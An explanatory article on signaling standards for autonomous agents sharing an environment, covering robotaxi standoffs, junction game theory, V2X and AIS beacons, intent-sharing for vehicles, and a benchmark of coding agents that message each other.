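# Signaling standards for autonomous agents that share an environment

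## Why agents that share a space need agreed signals

A signaling standard is a published agreement on which messages or visible signs agents give, what those signals mean and how receivers should respond. Turn signals on cars and ships' lights at night follow such standards. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a driverless taxi, an uncrewed ship or a program that edits files for its owner. Agents from different makers now share roads and computer systems, but they lack the nods and hand-waves people use to coordinate in difficult situations.

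Suppose two driverless vehicles on crossing roads reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each can detect the other and brake in time, but neither has any information about what the other's software will do next. Software agents can also interfere with each other. If two agents open the same configuration file, change different lines, and each save the whole file, the later save overwrites the earlier change, and neither agent receives an error.

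In October 2026, three robotaxis, one each from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla, became deadlocked on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. A Chinese technology report, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), describes a bystander's video of the incident. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Tesla repeatedly reversed to make room and came forward again without breaking the deadlock. Each car relied on its own sensors and software and had no communication channel with the other companies' cars. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, mentions earlier two-car "duels" and calls this the first three-way standoff on film. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that about a week later a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla stuck between two Waymos. These anecdotes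 do not show how often such standoffs occur.

The junction, the file and the narrow street are all cases of contention, in which two or more agents want the same space, object or resource at conflicting times. A standard can help agents announce themselves, yield and settle contention. Agents announce themselves by sending a beacon, a short message broadcast repeatedly, giving the sender's identity or type, position and motion. They can also use intent-sharing, which means broadcasting a planned path or action so that others need not predict it. Yielding usually follows a right-of-way rule, which sets in advance which of two agents gives way, so they need not negotiate. Where no such rule picks a winner, software often settles the contention with a lock, a claim that stops other agents from changing a resource until the holder releases it. The main alternative is optimistic concurrency, which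 lets agents work without locks but rejects a change if anything it relied on has since changed. Either method would have saved the lost line in the configuration file.

### The junction game

The value of a standard depends on what happens without one, and a simple game with two vehicles makes this easy to work out. Each vehicle chooses to go or wait. A vehicle that goes alone gets 1, a vehicle that waits gets 0, and if both go, they collide and each gets −9.

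Let *p* be the probability that the other vehicle goes. Going then yields 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −9 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 10*p*, while waiting always yields 0. Going is therefore better when *p* is below 0.1, and waiting is better when it is above. If nothing distinguishes the vehicles, the only stable probability for both is 0.1. This is the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

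When each vehicle goes with probability 0.1, both go and collide in 1% of meetings, both wait in 81%, and one gets across in the remaining 18%. The average payoff to each vehicle is exactly zero because the rare collisions cancel the whole benefit of the successful crossings. Trying again after both wait doesn't help. If the payoffs are the same at every attempt, going with probability 0.1 is still an equilibrium, so a meeting takes about five attempts to resolve and one in nineteen meetings ends in a crash.

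More caution makes collisions rarer but makes it more likely that both vehicles will wait. If a collision carries a penalty of *c*, each vehicle goes with probability 1/(1 + *c*) in equilibrium. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 reduces collisions to one meeting in ten thousand, but both vehicles then wait in 98% of meetings. The game is far too simple to model the Austin street, but it suggests why several very careful cars might block it.

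A public rule that names one vehicle to go in each meeting, choosing each half the time, would eliminate both collisions and double waits. The rule could be a traffic light or simply "the vehicle on the right goes". Neither vehicle gains by disobeying, because the named vehicle gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting, while the other gets 0 by waiting and −9 by going. Each vehicle averages 0.5, and no other arrangement could do better for both, since a single crossing produces a total payoff of at most 1.

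The original game has two other equilibria, one where the first vehicle always goes and one where the second always does. Either would work, but the vehicles have no way to settle on the same one.

### Conventions, suggestions and social laws

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of conventions on this kind of problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms and expects the rest to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and if all but one person conform, everyone wants the last person to conform too. Some other regularity would have served as well, so the convention is arbitrary. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the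 right is the standard example.

Right-of-way rules fit the definition less neatly. A driver who keeps to the right wants others to do so too, but in the junction game the vehicle that has to wait gets 0 whether the other goes or hesitates, so it has no reason to care whether the other obeys. In related games, such as "chicken", the yielding player would do better if the other broke the rule and yielded as well. The economist Robert Sugden used that structure to argue that a convention need not solve a coordination problem of Lewis's kind. An autonomous agent gains from a right-of-way rule over many meetings because it sometimes has priority, but an agent that always has to yield gains only the avoided crash.

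Robert Aumann's idea of a correlated equilibrium covers traffic lights more comfortably. In the version that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives, chance picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain on average by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. In a two-player game, let *p*(*a*, *k*) be the probability that chance suggests *a* to one player and *k* to the other, and let *u* be the first player's payoff. The condition is that, for every suggestion *a* and every alternative *b*,

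Σₖ *p*(*a*, *k*) [*u*(*a*, *k*) − *u*(*b*, *k*)] ≥ 0,

and likewise for the other player.

Aumann's example is a game of chicken in which two yielders get 6 each, a lone yielder gets 2 while the bold player gets 7, and two bold players get nothing. If each player randomizes separately, the equilibrium gives each an average of 4⅔. A public coin toss that names one bold player gives slightly less, 4.5. A mediator can do better by choosing with equal chances among "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", and telling each player only its own part. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other is yielding too, and averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by defying. A player told to be bold knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5. So a mediator that reveals less can sometimes produce a better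 result than a signal that everyone sees. The junction game doesn't offer this extra gain, because two waiting vehicles get nothing.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people readily use shared signals to coordinate. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review experiments in which a large majority of subjects followed a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons they had. Skyrms (2023) notes that people learn correlated conventions in experiments, and that some of these give everyone a higher payoff than any convention of Lewis's type. These findings apply to software agents only to the extent that their builders have included support for the signal.

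In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, the computer scientists Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. Having one person program them all was unrealistic, and relying on negotiation or a central controller for every encounter risked overloading either one. They proposed social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer accepts and can rely on the others to accept. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

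Shoham and Tennenholtz then tested the idea on an idealized grid. If robots cannot sense each other, one law that works is to send them all round a single snaking route through every point. That prevents collisions, but a robot may have to tour the entire grid to reach a nearby spot. If robots can detect others one step away, the law can allow much more freedom. For this case, they laid a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original and gave priority at each junction to whichever robot came within one step first, with ties going to robots moving along columns. The two vehicles at the unmarked junction lack such a tie-breaking rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz also warn that a naive "give way to the right" rule soon produces deadlocks. If four vehicles arrive at once from four directions, each has someone on its right, so all of them wait. Nor can designers expect to compute good laws automatically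 in every case, since the general problem is NP-complete, and no efficient method is known for such problems.

The guarantees hold only if every programmer abides by the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that the theory had assumed this, and that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

### Statements, commitments and enforced rules

The least credible kind of signal is what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. The paper uses two tests for statements about plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to carry out the plan. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I am going to the restaurant on Main Street" passes both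 tests between friends who want to eat together.

Agents need a shared language to communicate. Farrell and Rabin note that it can always be rational to treat messages as noise, and that "swordfish" could mean "high ability" if both sides understood it that way. They set these possibilities aside because people already share a language, but agents from different makers share one only if a standard supplies it.

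Even with a shared language, talk can fail when interests conflict. Suppose both vehicles at the junction send one message at the same moment, either "I am going" or "after you". Suppose also that a lone "I am going" decides the matter, and that any other pair of messages puts them back in the original game, which is worth zero. Sending "after you" always yields 0, while sending "I am going" yields 1 if the other defers and 0 otherwise. Both therefore send "I am going" every time and end up back in the original game. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied a milder conflict, in which even the loser prefers agreement to a clash, and found that talk brings partial but never complete coordination. Farrell and Rabin conclude that a rigid convention may do better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation.

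A stronger signal is a commitment, which Schelling describes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) as a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice that works only if the other side can see it. When two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, the driver who visibly cannot back up wins. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, reports that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first showing how much the ability to commit matters. But commitment is a dangerous basis for assigning right of way. Schelling observes that when messages take time to arrive, both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions, and that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage. At a junction, that would reward vehicles for being unable to stop or receive messages.

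An enforced rule is backed by someone who can punish or physically prevent violations. A police officer directing traffic, for example, can write tickets. Schelling describes a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and directs cars with the same gestures but only the power of suggestion. Drivers comply because even those who have to wait get out of the jam sooner than they would without direction.

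In the junction game, the vehicle told to wait obeys an unenforced signal because going would risk a crash with the other vehicle. If it expects the other to brake for an intruder more than 90% of the time, it gains by going out of turn. Others can therefore exploit a fleet that almost always brakes, unless a penalty replaces the risk of a crash as the deterrent. Against a vehicle that always brakes, the probability of a penalty times its size must be at least 1, the value of the stolen turn. If the authorities catch one violation in ten, the penalty must be at least 10.

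### Forged senders and dishonest ones

False signals can come from spoofing or from authenticated falsehoods. Spoofing means sending signals under a false identity, or for an agent or object that does not exist. For example, someone at the roadside with a radio could broadcast beacons for an imaginary truck. An authenticated falsehood is a false statement from a participant whose signature and credentials are valid. A properly registered delivery van, for instance, might report that it reached the junction a second before it did. Checking signatures can expose the imaginary truck but not the van's false report, because a signature shows who sent a message, not whether the message is true. Catching the false report requires misbehavior detection, which means checking received messages against physics, maps, sensors and other messages.

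Farrell and Rabin's tests help predict what agents will lie about. A vehicle generally gains when others know its true position, because a misinformed neighbor may hit it. But every contender benefits if others believe it arrived first, whether or not it did, so the claim "I arrived first" carries no information on its own. The robots on Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid avoid this problem because they observe each other's arrival directly. A standard that replaces observation with self-reported arrival times reintroduces the problem. How much lying receivers can tolerate before they should ignore a signal depends on how much a mistake would harm them.

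### Roads, sea, air and software

Agents near a road junction have a few seconds to decide, and sometimes less than one. Radio signaling between them is called V2X (vehicle-to-everything) and includes vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages. Police and regulators can enforce rules on roads. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock, and that the company then recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control.

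Large ships may need several minutes and more than a mile to stop, so crews have to decide early. Most carry a radio beacon called the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Under the maritime rules, a give-way vessel must keep clear, and a stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed. On the open sea, usually nobody is present to stop a violation, and flag states, port authorities and courts act afterwards.

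Two airliners flying head-on can close at about 15 nautical miles a minute, which leaves last-resort avoidance equipment well under a minute to act. Controllers can give binding instructions in controlled airspace, and aviation authorities can ground an operator, but small drones flying low often have no controller watching them.

Software agents may act within milliseconds or spend hours on a task. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard that agents use to find each other and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable document that describes the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The owner of a shared system can enforce rules directly, by refusing a change before it takes effect or by revoking an agent's access. Companies that share no such system must rely on contracts and the threat of disconnection.

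## Broadcasting identity, position and movement

Beacons require very little cooperation between agents, because the sender doesn't need to know who is nearby and the receiver doesn't need to reply. The standard car beacon is the Basic Safety Message (BSM) in the United States and the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) in Europe. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS). All three repeat much the same facts about the sender, but at very different intervals, so the age of the information available to receivers also varies widely.

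### From sensor to warning

Suppose a car on a main road is 60 meters from a crossing and traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A second car, on a side road, is 20 meters from the crossing and traveling at 10 m/s. Both will reach the crossing in two seconds, but a building stands between them, so neither car's cameras or radar can detect the other.

The first car measures its position, speed and heading. Under the European standard, which the standards body ETSI (2026) revised in May, the car's software checks at least every 100 milliseconds whether a new message is due. If so, it gathers the latest data, encodes them and passes the message on for transmission within 50 milliseconds. The transmitted message carries a digital signature. Its time stamp records when the car measured its position, not when it sent the message.

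The radio broadcasts the message to every equipped vehicle in direct range, and the receivers do not forward it. The second car decodes it and adds the sender to a map of its surroundings. If the message gives position *x*₀ and speed *v*₀ at time *t*₀, the simplest estimate of the sender's position along the road at a later time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *v*₀(*t* − *t*₀).

The second car projects its own movement in the same way, calculates that both cars would reach the crossing at the same moment, and warns its driver or brakes.

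The standards constrain sending much more tightly than receiving. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Guidance for day 2 and beyond roadmap* (2019), from an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organizations, leaves reception and warnings to each carmaker, partly so that carmakers can compete and partly because they are liable for how their cars use the information. Two cars that receive the same beacon may therefore warn their drivers at different times, or only one may give a warning.

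### What cars send, and when

*Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications* (McGurrin, 2012), written for the US Department of Transportation, describes the two parts of the BSM. Cars broadcast Part 1 about ten times a second, and it contains position, speed, heading, acceleration, steering wheel angle and vehicle size. Part 2 holds optional data that the car adds less often, usually after an event such as the activation of its antilock brakes. McGurrin notes that the optional list is something of a wish list. For example, it includes the rate of precipitation in tenths of a gram per square meter per second, which carmakers may find infeasible to provide.

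These data can support the warnings listed in Iteris' *VS02*, which cover hard braking ahead, an impending rear-end crash, a vehicle in the blind spot, crossing traffic, oncoming traffic during a left turn, and another vehicle's loss of control.

A CAM always includes the sender's type, position and fast-changing data such as speed and heading. The sender adds slower-changing data, such as the state of the exterior lights, at most once every half second. The CAM's sending rate varies, unlike the BSM's. A car sends a new CAM when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 meters or its speed by more than 0.5 m/s since the last one. It must send at least one a second, even when parked with the system running, and at most ten. After rapid changes, such as those in a sharp turn, the car keeps the shorter interval for up to three more messages before it returns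 to the slower schedule.

On a straight road at constant speed, only the 4-meter threshold matters. A car that checks every 100 milliseconds sends five messages a second at speeds between about 72 and 144 km/h, and ten only above that. *Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes* (Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger, 2023) compared this schedule with the messages sent by three production Volkswagens in ordinary traffic around Ingolstadt, Germany. The cars averaged 2.95 messages a second in town, 4.89 on rural roads and 7.26 on a motorway without a speed limit. Some messages went out slightly before the car reached any threshold, perhaps because of positioning errors. Each car drove the route once, with the same driver, so the averages are only a rough guide to other cars and roads.

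Neither car beacon reveals who owns the vehicle. The identifier in a CAM lets a receiver link successive messages, but the car changes it periodically to make tracking harder. In the Ingolstadt drives, the Volkswagens kept the same identifier for 17.5 to 28.5 minutes. The CAR 2 CAR consortium, cited by Bauder and colleagues, recommends changing it every 800 meters or every two to six minutes.

### How old the receiver's picture gets

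A car at 30 m/s travels 3 meters between BSMs. If the receiver misses two in a row, its latest information is 0.3 seconds old just before the next one arrives, and the sender has moved 9 meters. The same car sends a CAM every 0.2 seconds and travels 6 meters between messages. After two missed CAMs, the receiver's latest information can be 0.6 seconds old, and the sender 18 meters from its reported position. The time needed to prepare each message can add another 1.5 meters.

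These distances overstate the problem, because the receiver can project the car's position forward. If the speed stays constant, the projection remains accurate however old the message is. If the car brakes with deceleration *a* just after sending, the position error after time *t* is ½*at*². For hard braking at 8 m/s² and a gap of 0.3 seconds, the error is 0.36 meters, and the receiver also overestimates the car's speed by 2.4 m/s.

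The CAM thresholds partly compensate for the slower basic rate because they make a car send most often when the assumption of constant speed no longer holds. Braking at 8 m/s² changes the car's speed by 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second. This exceeds the 0.5 m/s threshold, so the car begins sending every 100 milliseconds if the channel allows it.

### Hazard warnings

A beacon describes only its sender, and only to vehicles in direct range. European vehicles have a second message for dangers, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM). A vehicle sends one when it detects a defined event, such as a stationary vehicle, bad weather or an approaching emergency vehicle. The message applies to a specific area, for example the lanes that lead toward roadworks. Vehicles in that area can relay it beyond the sender's range, and the sender can repeat it for as long as the event lasts.

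ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Framework; Basic principles; Release 2* (2026) distinguishes information that vehicles need to act within about a second from warnings given to drivers at least several seconds ahead. The first kind must be more accurate. A position error of a few meters hardly matters in a warning about a traffic jam a kilometer away, but it can make a car appear to be in the wrong lane when another vehicle is deciding whether to brake.

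### The ship beacon

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) identifies ships openly. Class A equipment is the type that meets the international carriage rules for ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, its 168-bit position report gives the ship's radio identity number, position, speed and course over the ground, heading, rate of turn and navigational status, such as "at anchor" or "aground". A separate message every six minutes adds the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions, draft, destination and expected arrival time.

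The reporting interval depends on what the ship is doing. These are the main Class A intervals in ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), the current international specification, with the distance a ship covers between reports at the top of each speed band:

| Ship's condition | Interval | Distance between reports |
|---|---|---|
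| At anchor or moored, no faster than 3 knots | 3 minutes | – |
| Up to 14 knots | 10 seconds | 72 meters |
| Up to 14 knots, changing course | 3⅓ seconds | 24 meters |
| 14 to 23 knots | 6 seconds | 71 meters |
| 14 to 23 knots, changing course | 2 seconds | 24 meters |
| Above 23 knots | 2 seconds | depends on speed |

The schedule works roughly like the CAM's distance threshold, limiting travel between reports to about 70 meters on a straight course and 24 meters in a turn. A ship at 20 knots moves about 185 meters between received reports if two in a row are lost. A position that old would be useless at a road junction but is often tolerable at sea, where crews act minutes ahead. Smaller craft with Class B equipment report less often, usually every 30 seconds, so a boat at 14 knots travels 216 meters between reports.

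Some AIS data depend on the crew. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG AIS Encoding Guide* (2015) reminds mariners to update their navigational status when they anchor, because this cuts reports to one every three minutes and eases congestion. If the crew forgets to change the status back on departure, the equipment resumes reporting every 10 seconds once the ship exceeds 3 knots, but it still reports the ship as anchored.

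### Crowded channels

All the beacons in an area share a limited amount of radio time. If two radios transmit at once on the same channel, a receiver within range of both may lose one message or both. If each message occupies the channel for half a millisecond, 200 cars within range of one another, each sending ten messages a second, would fill the channel.

Sending less often can give receivers fresher information when the channel is congested. In a hypothetical case where each car sends ten messages a second and congestion destroys 80% of them, a receiver gets a message from each car every half second on average. If halving the rate reduces losses to 10%, it gets one about every 0.22 seconds.

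Under ETSI's solution for CAMs, each car adjusts its minimum interval between messages to the load on the channel, within a range of 100 milliseconds to one second. Cars also start their checks at random moments so that they do not all transmit at once. A car can also reduce its transmission power, which shortens its range and leaves the channel free for vehicles farther away.

The minimum interval takes precedence over the movement thresholds. At the one-second limit, a car that brakes hard just after sending a CAM must wait a second to send another. If the next two CAMs were lost, the receiver's latest report would be three seconds old before another arrived. For a car braking from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², the projected position would then be 36 meters too far ahead. A hazard message can report the braking separately, but it must also be sent over a crowded channel.

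AIS divides radio time into repeating frames, each made up of slots, and every Class A report includes data that help nearby stations plan their next transmissions without interfering with one another. The reporting intervals were a compromise between channel load and the required performance, according to an earlier version of the specification (ITU, 2006). One type of Class B equipment reports less often when fewer than half the slots have been free in each of the last four frames. A boat at 20 knots on a steady course then reports every 30 seconds instead of every 15. The equipment returns to its normal rate only when at least 65% of the slots have been free for four frames, and the gap between the two thresholds stops it from switching back and forth. The rule does not apply to Class A ships, so the smaller craft give up radio time to them.

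It remains uncertain how well rate control would work among thousands of production cars. Bauder and colleagues met so few other equipped vehicles that channel load did not affect their measurements.

### Predicted and observed safety gains

The best-known estimate of what car beacons could achieve comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), which proposed to require V2V radios in all new cars and light trucks. The agency put the radios' range at 300 meters or more, nearly double that of some onboard sensors, and emphasized that radio works around corners and through other vehicles. It calculated the benefits of two warnings that depend on this ability. Intersection Movement Assist warns of a vehicle on a crossing road, and Left Turn Assist warns a driver who is about to turn across oncoming traffic.

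NHTSA estimated that in 2051, thirty years after the rule took effect, the two warnings could prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year. The United States averaged about 5.5 million police-reported crashes and 33,020 deaths a year in 2010–2013, so that is about 8–11% of crashes but only 3–4% of deaths. The agency estimated the annual cost at $2.2–5.0 billion, or about $135–300 per new vehicle, and the annual benefit at $53–71 billion.

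NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* modeled these figures from the number of relevant crashes, the expected spread of radios and warning software, and the estimated effectiveness of each warning. The rule would have required only the radios, and NHTSA assumed that carmakers would add the warnings voluntarily, about as fast as they had adopted other safety technology. It also modeled warnings to human drivers, so the estimates do not carry over directly to driverless fleets. An automated car might react faster to the same beacon, or might already have slowed for the blind corner.

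The benefit depends heavily on how many vehicles have the equipment. If a fraction *q* of vehicles has working radios and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles in an encounter are equipped with probability *q*². The system can help in only 1% of encounters at 10% adoption, 25% at 50% adoption, and 81% at 90% adoption. The first buyers pay for a radio that rarely has another vehicle to communicate with. NHTSA used this network effect as its main argument for a mandate, but predicted very low benefits in the first years even with a mandate.

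There appears to be no observed crash reduction, from either road trials or insurance claims, to compare with these estimates, even in 2025 and 2026. The Ingolstadt measurements show that production cars transmit roughly as the standard prescribes, but not whether their drivers have fewer crashes. While equipped cars seldom meet, a benefit would also be hard to detect in insurance claims. The safety case for V2V beacons therefore depends on a plausible mechanism and a model, neither of which has been confirmed on real roads.

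### Where the rules and radios stand

The United States proposed a mandate but later abandoned it. NHTSA (2014) began the rulemaking, and the full proposal followed in January 2017. It was based on Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi, but would have accepted other radios that could exchange messages with DSRC equipment. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) then emerged as a rival. It uses mobile-phone technology but can send messages directly between vehicles without a cell tower.

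In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio spectrum, gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to unlicensed uses. It kept 30 for transportation and required 20 of those to move from DSRC to C-V2X. In April 2023, the FCC issued a waiver allowing C-V2X deployment to begin. NHTSA withdrew its proposal that November. In its notice (Federal Register, 2023), the agency cited the new technology and the spectrum decision, and called for significant analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard is appropriate. It still described the technology as having "tremendous promise", but the withdrawal left carmakers with no federal requirement to install it.

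Volkswagen has sold cars with V2X radios in Europe since 2019, and its Golf 8, ID.3 and ID.4 were the only such models on the market when Bauder and colleagues ran their tests. An EU directive from 2010, amended in 2023, covers systems that let road users exchange secure messages without prior knowledge of each other. The industry association 5GAA nevertheless finds in *Road traffic operation in a digital age* (2025, updated July 2026) that the gap to a seamless V2X service across a country "remains huge". Carmakers, navigation companies and road operators mostly run separate systems and connect them through individual agreements. 5GAA promotes a network-based way to link these systems, so it has an interest in emphasizing the gap.

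China's national society of automotive engineers, CSAE (2017), published a V2X message standard that draws on both the American and European standards. Cars built to the different standards may still be unable to interpret one another's messages, and the existence of a Chinese standard does not show how many cars in China transmit.

### The missing plan

Beacons would only have repeated what each car's sensors already showed, so better coverage would not have freed the three robotaxis in Austin. Similarly, two vehicles waiting at the unmarked junction could broadcast a speed of zero ten times a second, but those messages would not show which vehicle will go first.

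Beacons contain some clues to what a vehicle or ship will do next. Brake status and steering angle can reveal a maneuver before the vehicle's path has visibly changed, but only once the driver or software has begun it. The BSM's path data cover the last few seconds of travel. The latest CAM standard has a field for a predicted path, but it is optional. AIS includes a flag for ships engaged in special passing arrangements on inland waterways. Elsewhere, AIS may give a ship's destination port, but not the side on which the ship intends to pass an oncoming vessel.

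## Announcing plans before acting

An agent that shares its intent tells others what it plans to do, which ordinary beacons leave out. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains how a standard from SAE, an engineering society that writes rules for the car industry, distinguishes intent-sharing from status-sharing. A status message covers what the sender observes now, and an intent message covers what it will do next. Receivers do not have to accept the information, and the sender carries out its plan however they respond.

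### The planning loop

A car predicts how nearby vehicles will move, computes its own path for the next few seconds and broadcasts it. Cars that receive it plan around it and broadcast their own new paths, which the first car uses the next time it plans. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback could make every car's predictions more accurate.

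A plan stays useful for longer than a position report, so cars can send it less often. Under the rule that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues adopted, a car sends a new plan when its path has changed significantly since the last message (for example, to include a lane change) or when more than a second has passed. A car cruising steadily at 30 m/s therefore sends about one plan a second, compared with five CAMs. The one-second limit ensures that vehicles receive the plan soon after coming into range, even if it hasn't changed.

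Standards allow vehicles to announce their planned paths but do not require it. SAE's standard for coordinating maneuvers, J3186, has included planned paths as an option since March 2023. In early 2025, ETSI was still discussing a similar message for coordinating maneuvers. Cars that use the optional path field in the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) send the planned path about once a second.

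### Exact paths and looser promises

*Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) defines a vehicle's intent as limits on its motion over a fixed period. It uses limits because a human driver cannot commit to an exact path, although an automated car can broadcast the one its software has computed. In the paper's example, a car announces that it will spend the next 8 seconds in the leftmost lane at 29 to 32 m/s, with acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 m/s².

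If that car is now traveling at 30 m/s, the limits mean it will travel between 233 and 254 meters in the next 8 seconds. A status message alone leaves the distance much less certain, since a car that brakes at 8 m/s² could stop within 56 meters.

A driver on an entrance ramp can use these limits to decide whether to merge ahead of the sender. Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases for an automated car. The merge is free of conflict if it is safe whatever the sender does within its limits, in conflict if nothing the sender does within them would make it safe, and uncertain otherwise. Because a human driver's own behavior also varies, a human's merge is free of conflict only if it is safe for every way the driver might carry it out.

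When a vehicle announces tighter limits on its driving, such as how hard it will brake, other drivers face fewer uncertain cases and can take gaps they would otherwise have passed up. They then depend on the vehicle staying within those limits. If it brakes harder than announced, a merge that looked safe may end in a crash.

Wang and colleagues tested intent messages with commercial V2X radios in production vehicles. On a closed track, a car on the main road sent its status and intent to a human driver who was trying to merge, and an onboard system turned the data into advice. Drivers who received both status and intent messages merged more efficiently than those who received only status messages, and still merged safely. The team then sent intent messages on public highways to measure how many arrived, but used simulations to estimate how lost messages would affect merging.

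### Coordinated lane changes in simulation

To measure the benefit in heavier traffic, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a 5-kilometer highway with three lanes in each direction. Vehicles that reached one end reappeared at the other. Four-fifths of the vehicles were cars, with preferred speeds around 120 km/h, and the rest were trucks, with preferred speeds around 80 km/h. The team ran the simulation with 15 and 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane, and repeated it with a stationary vehicle blocking the right lane.

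A vehicle looked for a lane change that would benefit it within five seconds but was blocked by a vehicle in the next lane. It then used a request-and-response procedure to ask that vehicle to make room, but only if it predicted that the lane change would work once the other vehicle had slowed at 2 m/s² for one second. The attempt failed if unexpected traffic made the vehicle change its maneuver, or if it took over three seconds longer than estimated.

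In the baseline condition, vehicles predicted that their nearest neighbors would keep a constant speed. Assuming constant acceleration gave similar results. In the shared-plan condition, each vehicle had forecasts for the vehicles immediately behind it and for all vehicles up to 500 meters ahead.

| Highway | Vehicles per km per lane | Success with constant-speed prediction | Success with shared plans | Failures per vehicle per hour |
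|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57% | 85% | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| Clear | 25 | 41% | 79% | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| Obstacle | 15 | 55% | 85% | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Obstacle | 25 | 47% | 79% | 5.0 → 1.6 |

The 41% figure does not match the paper's counts. The paper lists 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures per vehicle per hour for that condition, a success rate of about 50%. The gain in dense traffic may therefore be closer to 30 percentage points than to 38. The other percentages match their counts, allowing for rounding.

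On the clear highway at the lower density, shared plans barely increased the number of successful lane changes, from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour. The success rate rose mainly because vehicles started fewer lane changes that were going to fail. This still helps, because each failed attempt can make another vehicle slow down unnecessarily. In denser traffic, the number of successful lane changes increased more, from 5.1 to 6.2.

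These results are close to the best that intent-sharing could achieve. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues computed the "shared" plans with the same movement models that drove the simulated traffic, so the forecasts were nearly perfect. No vehicle sent a false plan or departed from its plan without warning. Most of the remaining failures came from changes in traffic more than 500 meters ahead.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because vehicles with shared plans had better forecasts and took more of the traffic into account. A more sophisticated predictor than one that assumes constant speed might have achieved part of the gain without any messages. The simulation measured completed lane changes and did not estimate crashes avoided.

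Real traffic would include vehicles that announce nothing. At 15 vehicles per kilometer per lane, a car on a three-lane road has about 22 vehicles in the 500 meters ahead of it. If 90% of vehicles share their plans, all 22 will share them only about 10% of the time. The car could still predict what the others will do from their speed, but its forecast would be worse than in the simulation.

### Coding agents that share their plans

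Software agents can describe their plans in ordinary language and at any length. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether this helps two coding agents work on the same program. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents that use the same language model start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. The researchers wrote joint solutions to prove that the features are compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

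Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and couldn't see the other's changes. It could send a message at any time, and the message appeared in the other agent's next prompt. When both agents had finished, the researchers merged the two sets of changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed every test. For comparison, the researchers also had pairs work without messages and single agents build both features.

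| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs that could exchange messages completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. Messaging made no statistically significant difference to success, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on it. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

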